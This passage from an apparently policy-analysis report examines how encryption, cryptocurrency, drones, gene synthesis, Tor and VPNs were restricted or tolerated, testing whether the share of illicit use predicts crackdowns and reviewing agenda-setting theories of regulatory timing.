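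That leaves the other half, and the effect is weakest on suppliers with no American customers to lose. Many of the 700 known suppliers work in countries with no screening rule. The European act would help by adding a second large market with the same condition, and the biggest Chinese suppliers, including BGI, already attest to screening as members of an industry consortium. The American government has also begun to sort suppliers by nationality. A provision of American law reproduced in Counsel Stack's *50 U.S.C. § 3334e–1* gave the Director of National Intelligence 90 days from 18 December 2025 to set a policy that keeps the intelligence agencies from contracting with certain Chinese biotechnology suppliers. As with the ban on foreign-made drones, the restriction depends on the supplier's country, which is a poor guide to whether the supplier screens its orders.

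## Weighing who can enforce a restriction and who will resist it: encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Unlike with the other technologies, governments restricted encryption first and gave way later. While makers of synthetic DNA asked for a binding rule, American software companies spent the 1990s trying to escape the one on encryption, and in January 2000 they largely succeeded. The outcome depended on who could enforce the restriction and who could resist it.

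### Code as a munition

Until the 1970s, few people outside the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the United States, worked on encryption. The NSA wanted foreign governments to keep using codes it could break, so the United States controlled encryption exports. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a study that Congress commissioned, explains that most encryption products stayed on the State Department's Munitions List, which covers weapons. Companies needed an arms export licence to sell them abroad.

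Products with keys of up to 40 bits were easier to export. A key is a string of ones and zeros, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper has to try. Forty bits allow about 1.1 trillion keys. The government's own civilian standard, the Data Encryption Standard of 1977, used 56 bits, which allow 65,536 times as many. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation found a 56-bit key in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000. At that speed, a similar search for a 40-bit key would take about three seconds.

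The NSA also tried to slow the research. In the late 1970s one of its employees warned the organisers of an engineering conference that a talk by Stanford researchers might break export law. The talk went ahead after Stanford's lawyers looked into the matter. The agency put a secrecy order on a Wisconsin professor's patent application, then lifted it. From 1980 it settled for asking academics to show it their papers voluntarily before publication.

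These controls were aimed at foreign states, so nobody asked what share of encryption users were criminals. They did not stop Americans from using any encryption they liked within the United States.

### PGP

In June 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer and peace campaigner in Colorado, finished Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that gave anyone with a home computer encryption far stronger than the export limit allowed. He had hurried to finish it because a Senate bill urged communications companies to make sure the government could get readable copies of their customers' messages. A friend posted the program online, and copies soon turned up abroad.

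The Customs Service opened a criminal investigation of Zimmermann in 1993. The legal question was whether putting a munition on a network that foreigners can reach counts as exporting it. Prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996 without charging anyone or explaining why. Convicting Zimmermann would not have recovered the copies of his software already distributed.

The export restrictions were also hard to defend because they treated printed code differently from the same code on a disk. In 1994 the State Department allowed Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography* to be exported freely, but not a floppy disk containing the code printed in it. PGP's supporters used this distinction to export its source code, the text that programmers write and read. They published the code as a set of books, shipped the books to Europe legally, and had volunteers scan more than 6,000 pages back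 into a computer.

### The Clipper chip

By the early 1990s the FBI was worried about criminals at home as well. In 1992 the phone company AT&T announced a device that would encrypt ordinary calls, and the National Research Council describes the government's response as partly an effort to head off a mass market for such things. On 16 April 1993 the White House proposed the Clipper chip, which offered strong encryption with a way in for the police:

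1. Each chip had its own permanent key. The government split a copy in two and gave the halves to two different agencies.
2. For each call, the two phones agreed on a temporary key and used it to scramble the conversation.
3. The chip sent that temporary key along with the call, locked under the chip's permanent key.
4. Police with a court order could collect both halves, unlock the temporary key and listen.

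Nearly all the written comments the government received were hostile, but it still adopted the standard in February 1994, as a voluntary one. A few months later Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that the chip used only a 16-bit checksum to verify that a call included the information police needed. A user could find a fake that passed by trying at most 65,536 possibilities, and then talk in private. Few people outside government bought the phones. Foreign customers had no reason to want a phone whose keys were kept in Washington, and criminals could buy something else.

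The FBI then sought a law requiring that encryption sold inside the United States give police access. The House Intelligence Committee approved such a requirement in September 1997, but the House Commerce Committee voted down a similar proposal later that month. Congress has never passed such a law.

### How the controls came off

The National Research Council's committee had already advised against that kind of law in its May 1996 report. It recommended that no law bar any form of encryption within the United States, and that the government gradually relax export controls without abolishing them. It wanted 56-bit products to be easy to export. The committee thought widespread private use was "inevitable in the long run" and that keeping some controls would only "buy time" for the NSA to adapt. Of its 16 members, 13 had clearance to see the secret evidence, and they concluded that the debate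 didn't need it. This mattered because officials had long hinted that critics would change their minds if they knew what the government knew.

At the end of 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the State Department's export control list to the Commerce Department's. But companies could export 56-bit products only if they promised to develop, within two years, versions that let police recover the keys, which revived the idea behind Clipper. The administration dropped that condition in 1998 and let banks and some other businesses abroad buy stronger products.

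Daniel Bernstein sued after the State Department said he would need an arms licence to publish Snuffle, an encryption method he had written as a graduate student at Berkeley. Judge Marilyn Hall Patel held in 1996 that source code is speech, and in May 1999 the Ninth Circuit agreed by two votes to one. In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), Judge Fletcher faulted the rules for making scientists get permission before publishing, putting no limit on officials' discretion, and lacking adequate procedural safeguards, such as a firm deadline for decisions on appeal.

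The hard question was whether code is more like an essay or a machine. Programmers read source code to learn how a method works, but a computer can also turn it into a working product. The dissenting judge stressed the machine, and one of the two judges in the majority saw merit in that view. The ruling covered only source code. FindLaw's *Controls on Export of Encryption Source Code in Jeopardy* (1999) thought it a "huge 'if'" whether the decision would stand, and it didn't, because the Ninth Circuit withdrew it that September to rehear the case. The rehearing never took place. (Whether AI model weights are speech is a matter for the rules on open models.)

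On 14 January 2000 the Commerce Department issued new rules that let companies sell encryption of any strength to most of the world after a single government review of the product. Programmers could post source code online if they told the government where it was.

### What did most of the work

Commercial demand is the strongest explanation for why the United States relaxed its export controls on encryption. Online shops and banks needed encryption that customers could trust, but in 1995 a French researcher broke the 40-bit export version of Netscape's browser encryption in eight days, using about 120 workstations and two supercomputers. By 1999 a House bill to lift the controls had 258 co-sponsors, a majority of the chamber. The White House announced that September that it would relax the controls, while the bill was waiting for a vote.

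The companies' best argument was that encryption was available abroad. The National Research Council warned in 1996 that the controls might stimulate foreign competitors. Three years later, researchers at George Washington University, working with staff of the firm that then sold PGP, counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, at least 167 of them strong. The firm had an interest in a high count, and the count didn't measure sales. But foreign customers who wanted strong encryption could plainly get it, so the controls were costing American companies sales while doing little to stop anyone determined to obtain it.

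The courts had a narrower effect. The administration had begun loosening its rules before the Ninth Circuit ruled, and other judges had sided with the government in similar cases. The 2000 rules on source code look like a response to Bernstein, since they removed the permission requirement that the court had objected to. The case had less influence on the rules for finished products.

The release of software that nobody could recall is the most famous cause of the end of encryption export controls, and probably the most overrated. PGP spread in 1991, and the controls lasted another eight and a half years. Meanwhile, Netscape and Microsoft shipped weakened products abroad because they had offices, employees and licences to lose. The National Research Council found that the controls even made strong encryption harder to get inside the United States, where it was legal. Once code is published,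 a government can no longer keep it from people who go looking for it, but can still influence what everyone else uses as long as most people get their software from companies that obey the law.

Under the dating rule used for drones, the American window for domestic use of strong encryption opened no later than PGP's release and has lasted at least 35.5 years. Exports had no such window, because the restriction on them predated PGP. That restriction ended 8.6 years after PGP's release.

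### Counting the encryption that police meet

Once encryption was lawful nearly everywhere, the argument turned to how much it obstructed the police. The best American data series on this comes from the courts' yearly Wiretap Report. In 2015, police encountered encryption in 13 of about 4,100 authorised wiretaps (0.3%), seven of them state and six federal, according to The Intercept's *Official tally of wiretaps belies government scare stories about encryption* (2016). In 2025, they encountered it in 525 of 1,735 wiretaps (30%), 229 of them state and 296 federal, according to the U.S. Courts. Police could not read the messages in 486 of those 525 cases.

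The trend is surely real, since the messaging service WhatsApp switched on encryption for all its users in 2016, but the exact numbers are unreliable. Prosecutors filed no data on 558 of the wiretaps that judges authorised in 2024, about a quarter of the total. According to a 2021 study by the courts' research centre, quoted by the law firm Zuckerman Spaeder, every county prosecutor potentially has "a unique interpretation" of what the form requires. The count can also miss cases where encryption is an obstacle, because a detective who expects it may not request a wiretap. Federal authorisations fell by 32% in 2025.

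Even a perfect count would not give the illicit share of encryption use, because it covers only suspects whom the police have tapped. WhatsApp's owner said in 2024 that the app had 100 million American users. The 525 encrypted wiretaps equal about five for every million of those users. That is far too low an estimate of the illicit share, since police tap very few criminals, but it shows how little we can infer from the 30% about an app's users.

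In 2017 and 2018 the FBI's director, Christopher Wray, repeatedly said that the bureau had been unable to open nearly 7,800 phones and other devices in a single year. In May 2018 the *Washington Post* reported that the true number was probably between 1,000 and 2,000. The FBI had drawn on three databases and counted the same phones more than once. It had used the inflated figure to argue for a law requiring access, and the mistake made its next request less credible.

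### Phones sold to criminals

WhatsApp and Signal use end-to-end encryption, so only the devices in a conversation hold its keys. Both apps are free to anyone. A few companies instead sold modified phones with similar encryption through resellers who took cash and asked few questions. The phones often cost well over $1,000 for six months. Police shut down four of the largest such companies.

| Network | Closed | Size, by police estimates | What followed |
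|---|---|---|---|
| Phantom Secure | March 2018 | 10,000 to 20,000 phones | Its founder got nine years in an American prison |
| EncroChat | June 2020 | 60,000 users | More than 6,500 arrests by mid-2023 |
| Sky ECC | March 2021 | 170,000 users | US prosecutors charged its chief executive, who denied wrongdoing |
| Ghost | September 2024 | several thousand users | About 50 arrests; Australian police charged the man they say built it |

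Britain's National Crime Agency maintained that people used EncroChat solely for crime. EncroChat said it was a legitimate business with customers in 140 countries, and defence lawyers across Europe argued that owning a private phone is not evidence of anything. The only proper count comes from France, where police had put software on the phones and read the messages. Germany's Federal Court of Justice cited it in March 2022. Of 380 phones used in France, the police tied 242, or 63.7%, to definite or probable crime. The other 138 were inactive or still unexamined. Even if all of those had belonged to honest customers, criminals would still have been a clear majority, but the count does not establish that they were the only users.

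In July 2021 a Berlin court refused to admit EncroChat messages, reasoning that the police had had no concrete suspicion against the individual users. A higher court reversed that decision the next month, and the 2022 ruling allowed the evidence throughout Germany. In April 2024 the EU's Court of Justice added that a court must disregard such evidence if the defendant cannot effectively comment on it and it is likely to have a preponderant influence on the verdict. This condition matters to defendants because France has kept its method of interception secret.

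After Phantom Secure closed, the FBI went further and ran its own network, using an informant to sell phones called Anom that secretly copied every message to the police. Australian police reported that every user in an early trial was a criminal, which was to be expected because the informant had supplied the phones to criminals. By June 2021 the network had about 12,000 devices and had led to some 800 arrests.

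These cases fit the ratio hypothesis well, but they also fit the US Supreme Court's file-sharing rule, under which liability depends on the seller's intent. Phantom Secure's founder, Vincent Ramos, told undercover agents posing as traffickers that the company had made its phones "specifically for this". The networks also had servers to seize, staff to arrest and hardly any lawful customers who would complain. Because all these factors were present at once, nobody can tell how much the illicit share mattered by itself.

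WhatsApp, with about three billion users, offers a limited comparison. If one in 10,000 used it to organise serious crime (an invented rate), that would be 300,000 people, more than used EncroChat and Sky ECC combined. Police have not tried to close WhatsApp, and they seem to tolerate more criminals on a service that nearly everyone uses than on one with few other users.

### The dispute since 2024

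In late 2024 American officials disclosed that Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group, had broken into at least eight US phone companies. At some of them the hackers reached information collected for court-ordered wiretaps. Critics of Clipper had warned for 30 years that others would eventually use access built for the police. In December the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, advised senior officials and politicians to use only end-to-end encrypted messaging. The FBI was more guarded and recommended "responsibly managed" encryption, meaning that companies could still answer a warrant. Part of the American government now had its own reasons to use encryption, and it was no longer easy to present the issue as a contest between privacy and security.

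Britain took the opposite approach a month later. In January 2025 it secretly gave Apple a technical capability notice, an order to keep the ability to help investigators. According to Tsai's *Two-Tier Encryption in the UK* (2026), the notice reportedly covered users worldwide. It targeted Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature that keeps the keys to a customer's online backups only on the customer's own devices. In February Apple stopped offering the feature to new British users rather than build a way in. Apple therefore holds the keys to those users' backups and can use them to answer a warrant. People who had already switched the feature on kept it, according to MacAnorak's *Two-Tier Encryption in the UK* (2026), but Apple has said that they will eventually have to turn it off.

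For new British customers, this counts as a closing after about 2.1 years. Britain could enforce the restriction because one company controls the feature. But these customers can still encrypt a file with free software before uploading it, as Zimmermann's users could in 1991, and Britain has not stopped Apple from offering the feature elsewhere. The main resistance abroad came from the US government. Donald Trump compared the order to something China would do, and in August 2025 the American director of national intelligence announced that Britain had agreed to drop the order. Within weeks there were reports of a new order limited to British users.

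On 19 November 2026 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears cases about British surveillance, confirmed that the government had given Apple a notice. Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, reports that the judges rejected the claim that confirming the notice would harm national security. A hearing on whether the notice is lawful is due in the first half of 2027. A government spokesperson argued that a judge can already authorise access to a suspect's home or car and that "the online world is no different". This comparison leaves out the main objection, that a change to Apple's system affects every customer who uses it, while a search warrant opens one house.

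The European Union has been arguing since May 2022 over a European Commission proposal for orders that could make services, including those with end-to-end encryption, scan for child sexual abuse material. Scanning an encrypted service would mean checking pictures on the user's phone before the app encrypts them, which is called client-side scanning. Opponents named the plan "Chat Control". According to Digital Watch's *EU states strike deal on chat-scanning law*, the member states gave up on compulsory scanning in November 2025 and left companies free to scan voluntarily.

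Voluntary scanning needs an exception to EU privacy law, and the exception lapsed on 3 April 2026. Agence Europe's *Despite expiry of ePrivacy derogation* reports that Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snapchat announced the next day that they would continue scanning. So for some months the companies that scanned were the ones relying on official leniency. A new exception followed in July and runs until April 2028. The European Parliament insisted that it exclude any message to which end-to-end encryption "is, has been or will be applied", in the words of the Council of the EU's *Outcome of the European Parliament's second reading* (2026). France voted for the text but complained in the Council's *Voting result* (2026) that this wording was "very broad".

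The permanent law is still unsettled. By late November 2026 the negotiators had provisionally excluded encrypted messages, according to anoni.net's *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026). Then a leaked proposal from Ireland, which chairs the member states' talks, dropped the explicit protection from the rules on voluntary scanning. *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026) quotes the German lawyers' association, which fears that this would let companies scan on users' devices. Nearly 600 scientists signed a letter against the plans, according to *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (2026) by Patrick Breyer, a campaigner and former MEP. The negotiators are due to finish on 8 December. If they fail, the temporary exception stays in force and continues to exclude encrypted messages.

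## Testing whether the share of misuse predicted the crackdowns

The ratio hypothesis fits the criminal phone networks but fits BitTorrent badly, so a single case could support either view of it. The table compares all five technologies, using the American window for each. The shares of misuse are the best measurements available, whether or not officials had them when they acted.

| Technology | Opening | Closing | Years | Best measured illicit share | Absolute scale | Outcome |
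|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File-sharing software | June 1999 | June 2005 | 6.1 | about 90% of files on offer | over 100 million copies of the software downloaded | companies that court infringers are liable |
| Camera drones | January 2013 | December 2025 | 13.0 | 22% of flights above 400 feet, some with permission | about 1,200 reports a year near airports | new foreign-made models barred, hobby flying lawful |
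| Cryptocurrency | January 2009 | none | at least 17.9 | 1.2% of value in 2025; 46% of bitcoin transactions, 2009–2017 | $158 billion in 2025 | owning it is lawful |
| Gene synthesis | December 2006 | none for private buyers | about 20 so far | unmeasured, probably tiny | no known attack, but a possible pandemic | screening rules for federally funded buyers from 2027 |
| Strong encryption at home | June 1991 | none | at least 35.5 | unmeasured | 525 encrypted wiretaps in 2025 | lawful |

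The drone figure comes from researchers at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University, who had altitude data for 6,037 flights. Of these, 573 reached between 400 and 500 feet and 781 went higher (DroneXL, 2025). Together, these were 22% of flights, though drones spent only about 10% of their flying time too high. An earlier study by the university tracked 192 flights over Daytona Beach and found that 21.5% exceeded the local altitude limit (AIN, 2018). The two studies used different limits, so the close match is partly luck, and neither measured smuggling or spying.

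### Across technologies

If the hypothesis is right, technologies with higher illicit shares should have shorter windows. Five technologies can be ordered in 120 ways (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1). One order matches the prediction exactly, and four more have a single pair the wrong way round. If the share had no effect, the probability of a fit at least that good would be 5 in 120, or 4%. Allowing up to two pairs wrong raises it to 14 in 120, or 12%, which few statisticians would accept as evidence. The test can therefore distinguish only a perfect or nearly perfect fit from chance.

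Two of the misuse shares have not been measured, so the ranking involves some guesswork. Encryption probably ranks above gene synthesis and below cryptocurrency. Forbearance periods that have not ended are counted at their length so far.

On those assumptions, and with 1.2% for cryptocurrency, only one pair is in the wrong order, because encryption has been open longer than gene synthesis. This gives the 4% result, which looks like support for the hypothesis. But with the 46% of bitcoin transactions that Foley and colleagues found, cryptocurrency moves above drones, and the probability of a fit this good by chance rises to 12%. With 1.2% again but BitTorrent representing file sharing, four pairs are wrong and the probability is 41%. All of these choices are defensible, so trying several and publishing only the best result would mislead the reader.

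The 4% makes the result look stronger than it is, because only two of the five windows have closed. The order of the other three shows only which opened first, not which will close first. There are 20 ways to pick which two close and in what order, so a random guess would get both right one time in 20. The drone window also closed because of where the drones were made, which has no obvious connection with how high people fly them.

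Total harm did not predict the crackdowns any better than the share of misuse did. Cryptocurrency has by far the largest measured total and remains lawful, while gene synthesis is heading for compulsory checks even though no attack has been recorded.

### Over time

Comparing a technology with its own past avoids comparing shares measured in different units, such as files and flights. Only cryptocurrency has a yearly series. By Chainalysis's count, the illicit share fell from 1.4% in 2017 to 0.15% in 2021, apart from a jump in 2019 that The Daily Upside attributes to one $2 billion Ponzi scheme in China. It then rose from a revised 0.12% in 2021 to 0.24% in 2022, according to City A.M.'s *Illicit transaction volume in crypto hit ATH in 2022*. Chainalysis later put the share at 0.61% for 2023 and 0.14% for 2024.

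If the hypothesis holds over time, governments should tighten when the share has risen since the year before and relax when it has fallen.

| Move | Policy | Illicit share | Fits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC refuses a bitcoin fund and warns about token sales, 2017 | tighter | down | no |
| China bans all cryptocurrency business, September 2021 | tighter | down | no |
| US sanctions Tornado Cash, August 2022 | tighter | up | yes |
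| SEC sues Binance and Coinbase, June 2023 | tighter | up | yes |
| SEC approves bitcoin funds, January 2024 | looser | down | yes |
| SEC drops its cases and Congress passes the GENIUS Act, 2025 | looser | up or down, depending on the firm | unclear |

Three of the six cases fit the prediction, two don't and one is unclear, which is about what chance would produce. The Chinese ban fits worst. It came in a year when the worldwide share of misuse fell by three quarters, although criminals' receipts rose 79% to a record $14 billion, as Vanian (2022) reported in *Crypto crime just hit an all-time high of $14 billion*. The ban is consistent with governments responding to totals instead, but Washington relaxed its policy in 2025, when the total hit another record.

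The matches between the share and regulators' actions are also weaker evidence than they look. In 2022 the share rose mainly because prices crashed and lawful trading shrank, while criminal receipts grew only slightly. The same crash ruined customers and angered politicians, so it could have caused both the higher share and the lawsuits. The approval of bitcoin funds in 2024 also has another possible explanation, since it followed a court ruling.

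Policy has since shifted again, and the crime figures don't obviously explain why. The CLARITY Act, which Trump had hoped to sign by September 2026, lost a Senate vote on 15 September, according to NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026).

For drones and encryption, there are only rough proxies for the share of misuse over time, and both rose without the crackdown that the hypothesis predicts. *Evaluating Small UAS Operations and National Airspace System Interference Using AeroScope* (Wallace, Kiernan et al., 2019) gives an average of 147 drone sightings a month by pilots in 2016 and 188 in the first three quarters of 2017. In that period the FAA eased the rules for commercial drone flights, and a court struck down the registration requirement for hobbyists. The share of American wiretaps that encountered encryption rose from 0.3% to 30% in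 ten years, and Congress passed no law against encryption.

### Between products of the same kind

The share of misuse predicts crackdowns better when two products work in similar ways but have different users. The United States sanctioned Tornado Cash but not bitcoin. European police broke into EncroChat, where at least 63.7% of the French phones had links to crime, and left WhatsApp alone. Governments have also moved against AI "nudification" tools, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes, while general image generators stay on the market.

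LimeWire and YouTube make a fourth pair. Richard Waterman, an expert hired by the record companies, sampled files on LimeWire and judged 93% of them to be under copyright or very likely so, according to *LimeWire Smacked Down for Inducing Copyright Infringement* on Eric Goldman's blog. LimeWire lost the case in May 2010. YouTube's early share was lower but still high. The evidence against the site in the Second Circuit's *Viacom Int’l, Inc., Football Ass’n Premier League Ltd. v. YouTube, Inc* (2012) included an estimate by Google's financial adviser that over 60% of its content was "premium" copyrighted material, and that only a tenth of this was authorised. That implies at least 54% of the content was there without permission.

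YouTube still won its case because American law protects a website from claims over what its users post if it doesn't know about the particular infringing files and promptly removes them when a copyright owner complains. The trial judge ruled for YouTube on that ground a second time after the appeal, according to the law firm Steptoe. The hypothesis is right about the order of this pair, but YouTube survived with mostly unlawful content because it had a working system for removing infringing files.

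The share of misuse failed to predict the outcome in one comparison, between Grokster and BitTorrent. About 90% of Grokster's files were infringing and between 64% and 99% of BitTorrent's were, but only Grokster closed.

In four of the five pairs, the product with the higher share of misuse was the one restricted. Coin tosses would do at least that well 19% of the time, and the pairs are not a random sample, since famous crackdowns are easier to remember than quiet tolerance. A product's share of misuse also varies along with other factors, as the criminal phone networks showed.

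### Technologies that stayed open

Studying only technologies that ended in a crackdown can hide a real effect or create a false one. Suppose there are 100 technologies, 20 with a high share of misuse and 80 with a low one, and governments restrict five from each group. A researcher who studied only the ten restricted technologies would find five of each kind and conclude that the share of misuse didn't matter. Counting the unrestricted technologies as well would show that those with a high share were four times as likely to be restricted (25% against about 6%).

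**Tor** is free software that hides who is browsing by passing encrypted traffic through a chain of other people's computers. It opens ordinary websites and also "onion services", sites that exist only inside the network, including most darknet drug markets. *The potential harms of the Tor anonymity network* (Jardine, Lindner and Owenson, 2020) estimates, using data from the points where people enter the network, that about 6.7% of users go to onion services on an average day in an average country. That makes roughly 14 probably lawful users for each probably malicious one.

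The estimate sorts people by the kind of site they visit, so it is only a proxy for misuse. Lindner acknowledges in *Which Countries Visit the Most Hidden Services Sites?* that some onion services are harmless and some ordinary websites are harmful. Averaging by country also gives Liechtenstein the same weight as the United States. Inverse put the daily total at about 150,000 of Tor's two million users, although 6.7% of two million is 134,000.

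The share of misuse is much higher when measured by sites instead of users. *Investigating child sexual abuse material availability, searches, and users* reports that researchers who surveyed 1,171 onion services in 2013 found that 17.6% shared child sexual abuse material, and called for an end to support for developing such services. No free country banned Tor in response. American authorities went after individual sites, such as Silk Road. CISA, with help from the FBI, advised organisations on how to protect their networks from attackers who use Tor, and said in the same advice that Tor can promote democracy.

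The comparison between countries fits the hypothesis less well. The share of Tor users going to onion services was 7.8% in countries that the monitoring group Freedom House rates as free, 6.7% in partly free ones and 4.8% in those that are not free. China, Iran and Russia, which have all blocked Tor, are in the group with the lowest share. Their officials would count reading banned news as unlawful use, which would make their share high. But that definition makes the hypothesis empty, because a government can always raise the unlawful share by outlawing more of what people do.

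**VPNs** hide a user's location by sending their traffic through a computer elsewhere. VPNs became a political problem in Britain in July 2025, when websites had to start checking users' ages before showing the most harmful material. Daily users of VPN apps briefly doubled to about 1.5 million, and ministers considered restrictions. They then commissioned a survey, the closest any government in these cases came to deliberately applying the ratio hypothesis.

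BMG Research's *Children's circumvention behaviours online* (2026) surveyed 2,299 people aged 11 to 17 and found that 26% had used a VPN and 7% used one to reach age-restricted sites, apps or games. Privacy was the most common reason for using one. Two days after the survey came out, *The UK drops its VPN restrictions plan* (Stan, 2026) attributed the government's decision to the survey. The technology secretary, Liz Kendall, cited VPNs' "legitimate privacy and security uses".

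The 7% is a share of all children, most of whom have never used a VPN. Among those who have, 22% used one to get to age-restricted material, and that is the figure an illicit share calls for. It is still a minority, and the government had a second reason to hold back. The minister responsible, Kanishka Narayan, acknowledged in a letter that VPNs aren't the main way children get past the checks, according to the Internet Society's *UK Government Confirms It Will Not Restrict VPNs*. Many simply give a false date of birth. A ban would have cost millions of adults something and stopped rather little. (Not everyone has reached the same answer. Before the decision, PC Gamer described Britain as a possible next domino after Utah.)

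There is no usable estimate of how much **security-testing software** is misused. Metasploit, free since 2003, packages working attacks that companies can try on their own systems and criminals can run on other people's. Pirated copies of Cobalt Strike, a commercial program that imitates an intruder, became popular with ransomware gangs. In June 2024 an international police operation led by Britain took down 593 internet addresses running unlicensed copies, and the licensed product stayed on sale. Germany made it a crime in 2007 to supply programs intended for hacking, but its constitutional court held two years later that the offence doesn't cover ordinary dual-use tools.

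With these cases included, four unrelated measures of misuse are 22% or 23%, but the outcomes differed. Tornado Cash (criminal money) was put under sanctions that the Treasury later lifted. Bitcoin (criminal value up to 2017) was lightly regulated. Drones (flights above 400 feet) were subject to a ban on new foreign models, for other reasons. For VPNs (young users seeking age-restricted sites), there was an explicit decision to do nothing. The units differ, so this isn't a fair experiment, but it is hard to see where anyone would draw a threshold.

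### Which came first, the crackdown or the number?

A crackdown can raise the share of misuse that seems to justify it. For example, a service might have 90 lawful users and 10 criminals. If the government threatens to close it, 80 of the lawful users might leave because they have alternatives, while only two criminals do. The illicit share would rise from 10% to 44%, although fewer criminals would use the service than before.

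Enforcement also changes what investigators can see, because new cases and sanctions link more addresses to criminals. TRM's total for 2023, the year of the lawsuits against the exchanges, rose from $34.8 billion at first publication to more than $58 billion, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Illicit Crypto Activity Hits Record $158bn in 2025* (2026). A researcher looking back would find more crime in the years when governments looked hardest. The firm's figures for the illicit share also vary by source. TRM Labs (2026) gives 2.4% for 2023 and 1.2% for 2025, while Infosecurity Magazine quotes 3.5% and 1.5% from the same firm. TRM Labs' *TRM's New Crypto Crime Report Shows Illicit Flows Hit a Record* (2026) describes a change of denominator that may account for the difference.

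Many of the figures didn't exist when officials decided. The FAA began registering drones in 2015, but the Daytona Beach study came out only in 2018. Foley and colleagues published in 2019, after the SEC took a tougher line in 2017. The French count of EncroChat phones was possible only because the police had already broken into the network. These figures can't have caused the decisions, though officials may have had a rough sense of the same facts. The clear exceptions are the British VPN survey, which BMG carried out in May 2026, two months before the decision, and the samples that judges had in the file-sharing cases.

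People with a stake in the answer also collected much of the data. A week before the British government's survey appeared, the VPN Trust Initiative (2026), an industry group, published a YouGov poll in which only about 1% of children had used a VPN to see content meant for older people. The poll found that 14% had used a VPN for any purpose in the past year, whereas BMG found 22% in the past three months. A shorter period should give a lower number, so the two surveys disagree, and I don't expect differences in wording to explain all of the gap.

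Children may also be reluctant to admit to any of this, especially when a parent has just handed them the survey. The Gambling Commission's *What do young people really know about Virtual Private Networks (VPNs)?* tried to avoid this problem with a list experiment. In the usual version, half the respondents see a list of harmless activities and the other half see the same list plus the sensitive one. Respondents say only how many apply to them, and the difference between the two groups' averages estimates the share who have done the sensitive activity, without anyone having to admit to it. Hardly any of the estimates that politicians quote were made this carefully.

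A source with a stake in the outcome isn't always wrong. LimeWire argued that Waterman's study was flawed because he had worked with the record companies on it, but the court disagreed, as the law firm Loeb & Loeb (2010) reported. However, LimeWire's lawyers could challenge the study's method before a judge, which doesn't happen with a press release.

### Targets and dates

The illicit share of use is better at predicting which products authorities will target than when they will act. Among similar products, the one with the larger illicit share is more likely to be targeted, particularly if most of its use is unlawful and a company runs it. This is a modest finding from five pairs of products, and the effect of the share can't be separated from that of the seller's intent or a shortage of honest customers. For a technology as a whole, the measured shares are mostly well under half and predict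 little.

The share of misuse predicted the timing of crackdowns even less well. Courts found Napster and LimeWire liable for much the same thing, and 87% and 93% of their sampled files, respectively, were under copyright. But Napster lasted 2.1 years and LimeWire about ten.

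## Identifying what else ends a window

If the share of misuse doesn't determine when a crackdown happens, other factors must. Political scientists have studied the timing of new rules for half a century, mostly in fields such as health, transport and the environment. None of their theories predicts a date, but four suggest what a forecaster should watch.

### Attention rises, then fades

In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), the economist Anthony Downs argued that public concern about a problem goes through a five-stage "issue-attention cycle". At first few people notice the problem, and then the public becomes alarmed and enthusiastic about a quick fix. In the third stage people realise what they would have to give up for the fix. Interest then declines, and in the last stage the problem gets only occasional attention. If Downs was right, a technology is most at risk of regulation in the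 second stage, when alarm is high and its users haven't yet realised what they could lose.

Downs relied on impressions, but Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, tested his idea by counting all the creations, replacements and abolitions of US federal organisations they could find between March 1933 and July 1982, 2,071 in total. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade, which came during the height of public concern or just after it. Activity did not fall back to its old level afterwards, and in five areas it averaged 66% higher after the peak decade than before. That figure probably overstates the effect, because the data for the 1930s cover less than seven years and one of the five areas is defence, which went through a world war. Even so, an agency usually outlives the public concern that created it, and it can act later without waiting for that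 concern to return.

### Remedies wait for problems

According to Mucciaroni's *The garbage can model and the study of the policy-making process*, John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) draws on interviews with more than 240 people involved in federal policy, mainly in health and transport. Kingdon described three processes that run more or less separately. Officials come to see some condition as a problem, specialists work up proposals, and the political mood shifts with elections and public opinion. A new rule becomes likely when all three line up, which Kingdon called a "policy window". The term can be confusing here because a policy window is an opportunity to end a forbearance window.

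Policy windows are short, so a proposal that nobody has drafted beforehand usually misses its chance. The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, was drafted well before its window opened. Prospect's *A right good scandal* (2026), a review of a book by the political scientists Pepper Culpepper and Taeku Lee, recounts that by early June 2013 the draft was almost 18 months old and lobbyists had buried it under more than 3,000 amendments. Four days after the member of parliament in charge of the bill complained about this, newspapers published the first of Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance. The European Parliament passed the bill the following March with only ten votes against. Most of the bill had nothing to do with the leaks, but it benefited from them because the text was ready.

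Kingdon's theory is hard to disprove because someone looking back at any new law can find a problem, a proposal and a favourable mood. Drafts that went nowhere are also easy to forget. Federal advisers proposed compulsory DNA screening in 2006, and the first binding condition was due 18 years later. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) lists ordinary obstacles, including competing demands, too few resources and outside shocks.

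### A new image and a new authority

In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones explain why policy barely moves for decades and then changes abruptly. They argue that a small group of officials, companies and legislators usually controls a subject, and keeps control as long as its public image suits them. Critics who can't win inside that group look for another authority that will hear them, such as a court or a different committee. Once one newcomer takes an interest, others follow, and the old arrangement can collapse within a few years.

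Their best-known case is American nuclear power. Safety worries replaced the image of cheap, modern energy, and opponents took the issue to courts, state regulators and new congressional committees. Orders for new plants had dried up before the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. Tobacco went through a similar change more slowly. According to Cairney and Zahariadis (2016), governments have at different times treated tobacco as a source of jobs and tax, as a harmful product that people are free to use, and as part of an epidemic.

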